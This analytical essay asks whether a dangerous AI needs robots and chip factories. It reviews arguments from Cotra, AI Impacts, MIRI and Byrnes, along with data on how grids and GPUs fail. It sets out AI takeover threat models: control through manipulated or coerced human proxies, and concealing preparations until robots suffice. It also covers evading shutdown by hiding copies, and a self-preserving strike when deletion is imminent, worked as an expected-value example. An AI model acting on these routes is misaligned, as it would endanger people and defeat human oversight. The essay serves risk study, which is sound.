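# Does a dangerous AI need robots and chip factories?

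## The question and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software, and it runs only on machines that someone has to build and maintain. The most capable AI systems run in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips that draw electricity from the grid. People mine the minerals, work in the fabs (factories that make computer chips), repair the power lines and replace failed servers. Here, "physical stack" means the power supply, data centres, chips and robots that AI runs on or uses, together with the industry that makes and repairs them.

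Does that dependence make an AI safe so long as it has no robots or fabs of its own? The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it matters a great deal. He wrote in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that few if any robots have the dexterity to fix overhead power lines or buried fibre-optic cables. An older version of his case, reported in Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination*, adds that robots able to build, fix and supply every machine in the world would be enormously complicated. They would need still more robots to service them, and those robots would need servicing too. Living things avoid this problem because they start from cells that copy themselves, but Lee saw nothing comparable in robotics.

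Those who disagree mostly argue that an AI could act through people. One reader of Lee's article replied that whole industries already get large numbers of people to believe false things and act on them, and doubted that humans were a safe "air gap" (the physical separation that keeps a computer off any network). Another reader answered that such movements depend mostly on the efforts of true believers, and wondered whether software could start one from nothing. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, argues that everyone on Earth would have reason to worry if a huge population of skilled people on another planet set out to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and that AIs without bodies are in much the same position. If Anyone Builds It's *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, the online supplement to a book by Eliezer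 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that a superintelligent AI, meaning one far beyond human ability, might not need robots, because a few human assistants might be enough.

Both sides could be right, because they are often talking about different disasters.

### Harm, control and replacement

Harm here means severe damage to people or institutions, whether or not the AI survives or gains power. Suppose an AI wipes a large hospital group's patient records overnight, and engineers shut it down the next morning. The shutdown doesn't undo the damage. The AI used the hospitals' own computers and ordinary grid electricity, and a chip factory would not have helped it.

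Control means that an AI holds lasting power over people who still do the physical work. Cotra and Lee discussed such a case in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a magazine interview. Despite his doubts about robots, Lee could imagine a society in which one AI model makes all the high-level decisions while people wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as they are told. He hoped that people would not put up with it. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* presents a more cheerful popular version, in which an AI has no reason to get rid of people because they are so useful. Neither case requires robots, since humans do the physical work. But the AI needs people to keep doing that work year after year, and it loses control if enough of them stop.

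Replacement means that AI keeps running indefinitely with no people left, or with none needed. If a grid transformer burned out a month after the last engineer had died, the data centre would lose power unless a machine could find or build another and install it. In this case, an AI does need robots and chip-making, or some other technology that does the same job.

The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* ends by making nearly the same distinctions. An AI without robots could kill everyone and itself, or rule by enslaving people, but it could not rule a world without people. Killing everyone therefore counts as harm, and counts as replacement only if the AI keeps running afterwards. The research group AI Impacts says that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI that still depends on people.

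Much writing on the subject uses one word for several of these outcomes. In Cold Takes, "defeat" covers both a world where AIs have killed all humans and one where they have enslaved or confined them, though the two have very different machinery requirements. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 462* (2026) that true takeover requires human redundancy, and that most of the extreme visions of doom involve an AI that no longer needs people. His claim is right about replacement, but whether it is right about takeover depends on whether the earpiece society counts as one.

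The outcomes can also happen in sequence. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, another online essay, argues that an AI could gain power through human proxies and then have them build what it lacks, much as twentieth-century dictators ordered the building of infrastructure and weapons. A commenter asked what an AI would do with such power if it could not run a civilisation without people. The reply was that it would convince everybody that the safety problem was solved, speed up the deployment of robots, and only then take over. An AI following this plan could start without robots but would need a great many of them to finish.

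### Self-sufficient AI

The most careful definition of the point at which AI no longer needs people comes from Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In *Self-sufficient AI*, published in January, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone less vague than "artificial general intelligence": a set of AI systems that, with their supporting infrastructure, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human "suddenly dropped dead".

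Cotra's essay, which first ran in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes what that would take. Just to stay switched on, the AIs would need swarms of robots to maintain the power system, the buildings and the chips inside them, and to replace parts as they wore out. To grow, they would also need robots to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuit patterns using light), and construct new buildings and power sources for the chips. Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and guard against rare events such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra allows that the machinery might eventually take the form of microscopic devices that copy themselves from common elements, as bacteria do.

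The milestone depends on what companies have deployed as well as on what the software can do, so a system could have every skill on this list and still fail the test. If people still built and maintained power plants themselves and then suddenly went extinct, an AI that could do the job but had never been given the robots might not get them working in time, though Cotra thinks it might find a clever workaround. Cotra also expects a murky period in which people still do scattered tasks in the chain and nobody can say how replaceable they are.

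She added that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. They might also reach self-sufficiency by manipulating or coercing people into building the infrastructure. For both reasons, she warned against waiting for an obviously self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place. Her milestone is the threshold for replacement, and an AI that falls short of it may or may not be capable of the other two outcomes.

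There are many degrees between full dependence on people and none. In the interview, Cotra and Lee considered weaker milestones, such as how many people a given population of AIs needs and whether those people must be experts or can just follow directions. Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. The number matters to her because once a few thousand or a few hundred are enough, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could keep the machines going. That would be control that depends on very few people, which is close to replacement.

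In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra grades automation by its effect on output. The post covers AI production, the whole chain of chips, fabs, fab equipment and power plants, which Cotra separates from AI research. "Adequacy" is the point at which machines could produce something, however slowly, with no people at all. No major sector has reached it. Farming, for example, uses far more machinery than it did a thousand years ago but would still yield nothing without people. "Parity" comes when removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would speed it up, as already happens in chess. Barely self-sufficient AI is near the bottom of this scale. AI research could move up the scale well before AI production does, so an AI might design its successors without help while still needing people for physical tasks as simple as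 replacing a fuse.

### More copies or more chips

An AI can multiply through software replication, which means copying itself onto existing computers, or through hardware production, which means making new computers. News that an AI system has "replicated itself" refers to software replication and is not evidence about whether machines could keep a chip factory running.

An AI could make a very large number of copies of itself without any new chip factories. Cold Takes worked through an example that assumes an AI able to do whatever a person working remotely could do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computing power used for training could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies might then earn money to rent more servers, or persuade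 human allies to rent servers for them. They could also rewrite their own code so that more of them fitted on the same chips, as Cotra notes, though she expects such gains to run out eventually.

Copying does not free an AI from the people who maintain the computers, because every copy draws on the same stock of chips and the same power grid. This dependence is the basis of the common reply that people could just unplug a troublesome AI. Cold Takes concedes that the risk of being switched off would hinder AIs trying to take power, but argues that this offers little protection, since a large population of them could probably find servers that nobody knew to switch off. That argument rests on a judgement about how well people would search, which the number of copies does not settle.

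### Persuasion, manipulation and the first attempt

An AI without robots will usually need people to do its physical work. If it has money, it could hire them. Otherwise it has to persuade them. *Levels of superpersuasion*, an online essay, describes extreme persuasive skill as one of the few ways an AI without a body could cause physical harm, though its author would be surprised by an AI more persuasive than a very charismatic leader influencing many people at once.

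Persuasion is changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, whether by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. Persuasive skill can serve good or bad ends, and *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) mentions both helping people to quit smoking and large-scale, targeted political manipulation. Karnofsky's list of ways to win human allies includes deception and blackmail, but also genuine promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. Someone who accepted such a promise knowing what it meant would have helped the AI without being deceived. Evidence that an AI can change minds therefore does not show that it can manipulate people, and protection against lies would not block every way an AI could get human help.

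The number of tries an AI needs to manipulate people also matters, because practice gives them a chance to notice. In machine learning, "zero-shot" describes a task that a system does without first seeing examples. Zero-shot manipulation succeeds at the first attempt, with no earlier trials on the people concerned. An AI that has to practise will fail with some people, who may complain, compare their experiences or save the conversation.

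According to a comment on *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, an online post, a super-persuader would have to train on a large population of real users, for instance by selling them things. Simulated users would help only so far, because some tricks that work on a simulation fail on humans. If that is correct, the training would be large and visible, but its purpose might not be, since advertisers already test messages on the public and keep the ones that sell. An AI could also practice on strangers for a long time before first approaching a particular power engineer, so its attempt to persuade her would be zero-shot even though its skill came from practice.

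*Slightly super persuasion will do* describes a more patient plan, in which an AI would back many human proxies, fail for years if necessary, and put more effort behind those who make progress. The plan can survive these failures only if each one goes unrecognised, or at least unpunished.

### What the evidence can show

The evidence is of several kinds, and much of it is argument, which can show that a conclusion follows from its premises. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* is a useful example because its premises are modest. It argues that an AI could be dangerous even if it manipulated people no better than the most skilled human con artist and could not improve itself without limit. It also assumes that the AI exists, has no restraints and has a harmful goal, so it does not estimate how likely any of this is.

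Industrial data describe the physical stack as it is now, including who works in it and what breaks when they leave. They are the best evidence of how much AI depends on people today, but they have gaps. Cotra said she was craving a detailed map of how many people, machines and power plants it takes to keep today's AI running. A count of today's workers also can't show how fast that number will fall. Forecasts address that question by recording what informed people expect, and Cotra and Lee differ by decades on when self-sufficient AI will arrive.

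Scenario studies tell a possible story step by step to show which abilities the story depends on. Vivid detail does not make a scenario more probable. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* states that nobody can predict exactly how a takeover would unfold, but that scenarios like this one become possible once AIs have the listed capabilities.

Experiments on persuasion measure real effects on people, usually with little at stake. Clark summarised trials from June 2026 in which AI systems were better than human experts at changing opinions on British policy and at getting people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity. The advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster, so the trials are strong evidence about persuasion but much weaker evidence about manipulation. They did not test whether an AI could get a technician to break a power station's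 rules.

Financial markets leave detailed records, so researchers can measure the damage that false news and false orders have done, although people were behind most of it. In simulated markets, researchers can study AI traders instead, but they have to assume how everyone else would react. Researchers can also test what AI agents, which take actions on computers instead of only answering questions, are able to do in a chosen setting, and study incidents to learn what agents have done outside one. People kept the electricity on during all of these tests and incidents, so they are far more relevant to harm, and perhaps to the early steps towards control, than to replacement.

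## Would an AI destroy itself by destroying people?

An AI that depends on people seems to have a selfish reason to keep them alive. The fullest version of this argument is *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a short essay that AI Impacts published in 2023. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) The essay responds to Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts does not dispute that people could lose in this way, but argues that the AI could lose too.

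According to this argument, an AI depends on the power grid and the chip supply chain, both of which people run. Chips wear out within years, and a few companies scattered around the world handle each step in making new ones. Much of what those companies know is the unwritten skill of experienced workers, which other organisations have found hard to copy. An AI that killed these workers would wreck the system it runs on.

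The essay's "suicide" claim also assumes that the AI has long-term goals, which it can pursue only while it exists. Writers on AI risk often argue that almost any such goal gives an AI reason to gather power and resources, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. AI Impacts accepts that reasoning but concludes that an AI that wants power to reach its goals should not destroy the industry its power depends on. Killing everyone before it can run that industry itself would be closer to murder-suicide than to a sensible way to gain power.

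The argument applies only to an AI that kills everyone before it has working robots and chip factories of its own. An AI that built these first and checked that they worked would not destroy itself by killing everyone. So the argument gives a reason to expect delay. How much protection the delay offers depends on how long it lasts and whether people would notice what the AI was doing in the meantime.

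### Four objections

AI Impacts grants that a very capable AI might work out how to do everything itself. But the AI could be confident of this only after trying, and if it killed everyone before then, its future would depend on skills it had never used. Good robots would reduce this risk but not remove it. The essay points out that most people have hands physically capable of any manual skill, yet still find it hard to learn a particular one.

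The AI could practise making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid before destroying people. AI Impacts replies that this should be fairly easy to detect, though it may be very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is deceiving its makers about what it wants.

People can notice something without objecting to it, which weakens that reply. A company that put robots into a fab to cut costs would know what the AI was doing there, be pleased with the results, and pay for the AI's practice. AI Impacts imagines people asking an AI to prove that it could recreate itself, for instance by designing von Neumann probes (spacecraft that build copies of themselves), and calls this an obviously dangerous request. A request to reduce the number of faulty chips from a production line would not look dangerous.

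Another objection is that the AI could enslave the specialists, or persuade them to cooperate, until it had learned what they know. The essay answers that the AI would need all of the relevant people, who live in many countries, and that this seems much harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group. Experiments are needed to find out how many people an AI could win over. But the essay may overestimate what the AI needs. Power engineers and chip technicians already do this work for pay, so the AI wouldn't have to persuade them to start. It would have to stop them from quitting when they learned who was in charge, or keep them from finding out.

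Finally, the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that an AI with long-term goals needs to survive to pursue them, while an AI without such goals has less reason to gather power, and so less reason to kill everyone. But some people do kill others and then themselves, and AI Impacts thinks the same behaviour in an AI would still be a problem worth considering, though a smaller one than an AI that kills to increase its power.

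One reader agreed that a power-seeking AI would need people for more than zero days and was interested in how many more. But the reader thought the essay's whole approach could not help answer that question, because it made no effort to "think from the AI's perspective". In the reader's view, someone who imagined being the AI and really wanted to solve these problems would have noticed obvious ways to make many of them smaller.

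One reader of the essay on the forum LessWrong listed ways an AI might survive without most people. It might find a much simpler way to make the hardware it runs on. It might control a fraction of today's population with implants and keep them working at the jobs it needs. Or it might already have enough automated industry to last for years while it learned to repair and extend the rest. The reader was close to certain that a future AI with good senses and good hands could recreate any skill people have had, but expected that the route to self-sufficiency that would take the least time and resources would involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations.

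Another reader argued that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would be competent enough to have secured its independence first, and would hardly overlook something as basic as its power supply. This is a fair argument about the AI Yudkowsky describes, which far exceeds human ability in every way. It works less well for weaker systems, because destroying things is usually easier than maintaining them. An AI could become able to do enormous damage years before it could run a chip factory. The reader partly acknowledged this, noting that AI systems so far fail in very inhuman ways even where they outperform people.

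### Robots or nanotechnology

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* examines what would end an AI's dependence on people and so let it rule alone. It explains why ordinary robots would be an awkward way to achieve this.

Factories full of robots are visible, and if people understood what the robots were for, they could attack before the AI was ready. Until then the AI would depend on a few data centres, which people could bomb, sabotage or cut off from the grid. It would also need electricity, which people can live without. If it took too long, somebody else's AI might catch up with it.

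According to the post, all of these problems would be removed by nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that build things with atomic precision, including copies of themselves. Such machines could multiply unseen, then kill everyone too quickly for anyone to fight back, and they would need no human operators. They are also expected to provide more computing power than chips do and to run on energy sources separate from the grid, so the AI could do without its data centres. Machines that grow wherever there are raw materials would replace the long chain of quartz mines, fabs and power stations. Nanotechnology is therefore the main exception to the rule that an AI needs robots and chip factories to replace people. The AI would still need physical infrastructure, but it could hide this and grow it by itself.

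In the post, all this takes weeks. The AI works out the right DNA sequences, laboratories make the DNA to order, and the first tiny machines start copying themselves a few days later. So even here the AI begins by using people, although they wouldn't know what the order was for. The author sees this as a weak point that defenders could exploit, for example by shutting down DNA synthesis laboratories.

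The speed is the most doubtful part. One online commenter accepted that such technology would let an AI live off the land, but expected it to take at least a year of real-world experiments. Another pointed out that no laboratory was doing the relevant research and that starting it would take years of preparation. If they are right, an AI would have to test its nanotechnology before relying on it, so the essay's point about untested skills would apply again. An engineered virus copies itself, as the nanotechnology would, but it cannot make chips, so an AI that released one would still need mines and factories afterwards.

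The post's author concedes that many people think nanotechnology and superintelligence are each unlikely, and the combination even less likely. The author therefore offers a slower scenario that needs neither. An AI takes over one country through human puppets. For about a year it has robots build more robots there, mostly underground, with chip fabs as the main difficulty. Then it attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

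This version replaces one unlikely assumption with another. The author says the hidden robot economy would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy, and a year is a very short time to build that, let alone in secret. The sequence is still useful because it shows an AI moving from controlling people to replacing them. For the first year it rules people but also depends on them, and it could survive killing them only once the robots are ready.

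### Using what people have already built

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that the dependence matters much less than this. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they guess that an AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it developed something better. It could take control of industrial machines that people had already made instead of inventing its own. Existing robots could build more efficient robot factories, and existing DNA laboratories could produce the AI's own biotechnology. Each stage would help to build the next until the AI was fully self-sufficient.

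They also don't expect a shortage of copies to slow this down. They estimate that around 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were probably running at any moment in August 2025, shortly after its release.

MIRI and AI Impacts disagree less than they seem to about the order of events. While an AI relies on human infrastructure, it has a strong reason to keep that infrastructure working and the people who run it alive. The MIRI reply describes an AI that waits until it no longer needs people before destroying them. The two sides disagree about how long that would take and how hard it would be for the AI to replace what people do. On this, MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares offer mostly an analogy. They write that a handful of humans started out naked on the savannah and built a technological civilisation from nothing, and they argue that a superintelligence would be cleverer and would start with the whole of modern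 industry.

The analogy leaves out that early humans could feed themselves and have children without any industry, so a failed experiment with metalworking did not end the species. An AI that loses its power supply cannot keep running while it tries again. The history of human technology may well show that an intelligent newcomer can learn to run an industry, but it doesn't show that the newcomer could survive a period when no industry was running. The MIRI reply avoids this gap by keeping people at work throughout, so it depends on people continuing to cooperate, knowingly or not, while the AI builds their replacements.

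### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

In the comments on his essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended the possibility that an AI could survive the gap. The essay discusses scenarios in which a small team's AI goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within weeks or months, using very little computing power. A commenter replied that these scenarios rely on an unstated assumption that a superintelligence could make logistics trivial. Otherwise the AI would have to acquire chips and robots slowly, as everyone else does, and people would have a much better chance of stopping it.

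Byrnes disagreed, even assuming that exotic nanotechnology does not exist. He thought a superintelligent AI could earn or steal a lot of money within days or weeks, break into most of the world's computers, and get people to do what it wanted by hiring, bribing, tricking or threatening them. It could use them to stop anyone from building a rival AI and to release pandemics. If the grid failed as a result, the AI could rebuild from very little.

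The commenter objected that those solar panels and robots were products of modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. A takeover that wrecked the economy would also destroy the AI's own supplies. The commenter estimated that recovery would take at least 300 to 3,000 years, because the AIs would have few chips and the easily reached resources would be gone.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment. Suppose every human suddenly dies, leaving one AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. Each time the robots find another chip and solar panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair each other.

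Byrnes asked what exactly would fail within months. He said that solar panels last for decades and that he had seen reports of chips lasting as long with careful treatment. There would be usable chips in ordinary houses and vast numbers in abandoned data centres. Students had already built crude robots for about $20,000 that could vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, although they had no fingers. Byrnes accepted that the AIs would need a long time to learn to make chips, even by a simpler method than today's, but said that they would have as long as they needed.

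The commenter replied that the power stations would fail and leave the AI without electricity within two weeks. Byrnes pointed out that he had put a solar panel in the story for that reason. He admitted that many household panels shut down when the grid does, so the wiring would take some work. But he thought a resourceful electrical engineer could solve this with car batteries and common parts, and that his AI could too.

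The commenter had not realised that the AI in the example ran independently of the grid, and then conceded that on this assumption it could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

The concession depends on Byrnes's assumption that one chip would be enough to run something as capable as a person. If each robot needed thousands of the best chips to control it, the AIs might run out of salvaged chips before they could make new ones. The robots would also have to be good enough to build other robots, which is much harder than cooking a meal. In a separate discussion, a sceptic suspected that each generation of robots made from scrap would be clumsier and less reliable than the last, while the originals wore out. Byrnes did not claim that the scenario was realistic. He was trying to find out where the two of them disagreed, and neither thought it was impossible for AIs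 to survive without people.

They still disagreed about time. The commenter had argued in the same discussion that it matters a great deal whether people have weeks, months or years. An AI that depends on big data centres would have to stay in them and try to subvert them while its owners could watch it, and researchers could use the extra time to make later systems safer. The commenter thought the hard part of a takeover was automating enough of the economy that people were no longer needed, not killing everyone.

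The two were closer on control. Joseph Stalin became a dictator with no more than human intelligence and charisma, and Byrnes asked why an AI could not do the same. The commenter replied that Stalin had waited for years, had started with a powerful party post, and had made and broken alliances. Stalin also had an industrial base to take over and people to handle logistics. The commenter added that a successful AI takeover would probably look much like this. On that view, an AI's dependence on people slows it down and makes it seek allies, but doesn't keep it from power.

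### When killing people would pay

Even if an AI could survive alone, it might not choose to try. The example below illustrates the choice. It isn't taken from any of the writers above, and its numbers are invented.

Let *p* be the chance that an AI survives and stays in power if it kills everyone now. Let *q* be the chance that it keeps power if it leaves people alive. Suppose the AI cares only about surviving in power, so success is worth 1 to it and failure 0. The expected value of killing everyone is then *p* and the expected value of sparing them is *q*, so the AI kills everyone only if *p* is greater than *q*.

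If *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.9, the AI has a 30% chance of lasting without people and a 90% chance of staying in charge with them, so it does three times as well by leaving them alive. This might describe an AI that has few robots and rules through willing human workers. If the two values are swapped, the AI does three times as well by killing people. That might describe an AI that has plenty of robots and faces a population trying to overthrow it.

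AI Impacts argues mainly that *p* is low today, and the exchange with Byrnes was largely about how low. But a low *p* is not enough to protect people. Suppose engineers have discovered what the AI is doing and are about to delete it, so that *q* falls to 0.2 while *p* stays at 0.3. The AI now strikes, even though it will probably die as a result, because doing nothing is more dangerous. In another online debate, one participant compared such a strike to chemotherapy, which people would consider only if they had cancer.

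People left alive might also build a second superintelligence able to challenge the first. The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* gives this as a reason for an AI to get rid of them. The risk of a rival is a reason to think that *q* is less than 1, but it doesn't raise *p*, and an AI that already held power might forbid people to build a rival.

*q* is the chance that the AI keeps power over people, so a high *q* does not mean that they are safe in the ordinary sense. An AI with *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.9 has no reason to kill everyone, but it has a strong reason to take control and keep the engineers working.

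The odds can also change while the AI waits. Suppose it expects to spend ten years building up its robots, with a 0.95 chance of keeping power during that time and a 0.98 chance of surviving alone afterwards. Its chance of success if it waits and then strikes is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93, which is slightly better than the 0.9 it could expect from sharing the planet with people indefinitely. An AI that reasoned this way would spare people today and kill them in ten years. Until then, it might look just like an AI that meant to spare them for good, since both would want more robots.

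### Where the reasoning lapses

All of this assumes an AI that thinks ahead, judges its chances correctly and acts on purpose. Each of those can fail.

An AI might care only about the near future. If it wants to achieve something by Friday, it needs electricity only until Friday, and it doesn't matter to its plan that nobody will be left to replace its chips in five years. AI Impacts is probably right that such an AI would have less reason to seize the world's resources. But the AI might still kill people because they were in the way of a short-term goal, or as a side effect of reaching it.

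An AI with long-term goals could misjudge *p*. If *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.3, but the AI believes that *p* is 0.95, it will strike and probably destroy itself. Such errors are quite likely, because the AI could check its estimate only by practising skills that might expose it. One online commenter cited the *Terminator* films, in which the AI Skynet starts a nuclear war too early and ruins its own ability to build robots. People who rely on an AI's self-interest to protect them are therefore also relying on its judgement.

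A catastrophe might also happen without any decision to kill everyone. A reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* described a disaster more like a nuclear meltdown than a nuclear war. In it, a successor to ChaosGPT (a program that somebody had instructed to destroy humanity) plays at being an evil AI without thinking through the consequences. It uses hacking and trickery to gain control of a large share of the world's computers, communications and power, with dire results for people. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to contact the right engineers, but nobody answers and the phones no longer work, so the program fails too. The reader was looking for the weakest system that could do the most harm, and suspected that an AI able to cause a catastrophe but unable to look after its own interests might arrive sooner than a more capable one.

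The AI's interests are also irrelevant when a person is giving the orders. If a terrorist group used an AI to help plan an attack on a power grid, the AI might have no goals of its own, including staying in operation, and the group might not care whether it kept running. Companies can try to make an AI refuse such requests, but it would refuse because of its training or safeguards, not because it needs spare parts.

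Finally, the argument gives an AI a reason to spare only the people it needs. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, which is only a few in every thousand people worldwide. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and many others to support them, so the true number is probably much larger. But an AI could still kill a great many people without cutting off its own supply of electricity or chips, and so without destroying itself.

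## The power, chips and labour that AI runs on

AI Impacts is right that people run the grid today and that only a few companies can carry out each step in making AI chips. Its estimate that the chips last about five to seven years is harder to check, because companies often retire chips that still work. Byrnes's estimate was decades. If an AI lost its human workers, the chips' true lifetime would affect how long it had to learn their jobs.

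### From quartz to data centre

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games and turned out to suit AI. Each one starts as purified silicon, which manufacturers melt in crucibles made of very pure quartz. Much of that quartz comes from mines around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. The manufacturers draw the molten silicon into a crystal and slice it into wafers, thin discs usually 30 centimetres across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, are the biggest suppliers of these wafers.

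The wafers then go to a fab. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, owns no fabs and relies mainly on TSMC, a Taiwanese company whose closest rivals are Samsung and Intel. Inside the fab, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface or add new material, and the process repeats for each layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that can print with it.

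A company that buys chipmaking machines still has to develop a process for using them. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says building his own 'TeraFab' chip fab may be the only answer* describes a modern process as thousands of connected steps, each with hundreds or thousands of settings that engineers have to tune. A company starting from scratch needs five years or more to develop one, and tens of billions of dollars to build a single fab. Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, is trying to do this by 2027 for about $32 billion. It licensed its transistor design from IBM, but nobody licenses the recipes for fitting the steps together, so its engineers have to work those out themselves.

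A finished processor is useless for AI without memory. In Hear This Idea's *Jon Y (Asianometry) on Problems And Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a 2023 podcast interview, the video essayist Jon Y explains that AI chips mostly multiply and add, but do so an enormous number of times. The hard part is supplying the numbers fast enough. A large AI model does not fit on the processor, and his interviewer recalled that fetching data from outside the chip takes something like 200 times as much energy as the calculation. Manufacturers therefore mount stacks of fast memory beside the processor, a step called advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, and TSMC does much of the packaging.

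The packaged chip then goes into a server, typically with seven others, and the server goes into a data centre with thousands more. Technicians there install the servers, replace failed parts and cables, and maintain the pumps, fans and power equipment.

An AI seeking control might find this concentration useful, since control of a few companies would give it control of nearly the whole supply of new chips. But chips already in use would keep running even if every fab closed, whereas a power cut would stop them at once.

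### What would stop first

Nobody has run a national grid without staff, so any timetable for its failure is an inference from how grids work. Supply has to match demand from second to second. Automatic controls can handle small changes, and protective switches disconnect a line or generator after a serious fault. But this equipment can't clear a fallen tree from a line, so an unattended grid would get weaker with each fault. In August 2003, even with people at work throughout, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees while a control room's alarm software was out of action, and the failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity.

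Power stations would stop at different times. Coal plants need people to move coal and clear ash, so many would probably fail within a day or so. Gas plants could run for as long as there was enough pressure in the pipelines. A nuclear reactor holds enough fuel for a year or more, but its safety systems shut it down if the grid becomes unstable. Hydroelectric stations would probably last longest, since operators already run many of them remotely and the rivers would keep flowing. Wind and solar farms also work with nobody on site, but most take their timing from the rest of the grid and disconnect when it fails.

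The commenter who debated Byrnes said the power stations would keep running for two weeks at most. That is plausible for a large grid with nobody in charge, and the real time may be even shorter. But some sources of electricity could last longer. An AI that had already taken over the control rooms could cut off most customers and keep one dam connected to one data centre. Grid operators do this kind of work from a desk, so the AI would not need robots for it. The dam might power the data centre for months, until something broke that needed physical repair.

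Data centres have only small reserves of backup power. Batteries cover the first few minutes of a power cut, and diesel generators typically have fuel for a day or two. Sudden changes in a data centre's power use can also destabilise a weak grid. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when all of them paused or restarted together, the data centre's power use could fall or jump by tens of megawatts. A swing of that size might bring down a small grid built around one dam, so the AI would have to keep its power use steadier.

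Cooling would fail along with the electricity, or sooner if a pump broke. Chips slow down as they heat up and then switch off to prevent damage. Even ordinary afternoon warmth made the speed of Llama 3's training vary by 1 to 2 per cent over the day. Cooling rarely causes trouble while people maintain it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 interruptions to a later Meta training run and attributes only two of them to the cooling system.

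If electricity and cooling lasted, working servers would be the next thing to run short. Software already deals with most breakdowns. During 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3, there were 419 unexpected interruptions, and only three needed significant manual intervention. But software often deals with a faulty server by taking it out of use. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two other Meta clusters where automatic checks run every five minutes. A server that fails a check gets no more work until it has been repaired and passes every check. With no one to do the repairs, the number of faulty servers would keep growing.

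Published figures give a rough idea of how long the spares would last. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, reports that IBM had failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month and that many of the failures needed repair by the supplier. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimates that a large system would need 5 to 20 per cent extra GPU capacity to cover failures. At IBM's rates and with no repairs, a 5 per cent reserve would run out in one to two and a half months, and a 20 per cent reserve in four to ten.

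The data centre would then begin to shrink, which matters much more for training an AI than for running one. In most large training runs the GPUs have to stay in step, so one fault stops them all. Salpekar and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and could take 10 minutes to recover, leaving only 44 per cent of the time for useful work. They raised this to 80 per cent with a redesign that lets the rest of the cluster keep working while one group of GPUs restarts. Copies of a finished AI depend on each other far less, so when a server fails, the copies on it are lost but the others keep running.

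### How long chips last

The most pessimistic estimate of how long GPUs last in data centres, one to three years, comes from a Tom's Hardware article by Shilov. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the claim to a screenshot posted by an anonymous investor, in which an unnamed Google architect, probably in a paid interview, guessed "three years at most" for heavily used chips. Goedecke countered with two company statements, which aren't proof either but are on the record. Google said it had eight-year-old AI chips in constant use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2020.

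Some of the best long-term data on GPU failures come from Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 2012 to 2019. In *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) analysed the 19,319 GPUs installed in Titan before 2016. They found 4,220 failures, or about 22 per cent. The true risk over seven years was higher, because the operators removed thousands of GPUs that were still working, which left those chips less time to fail.

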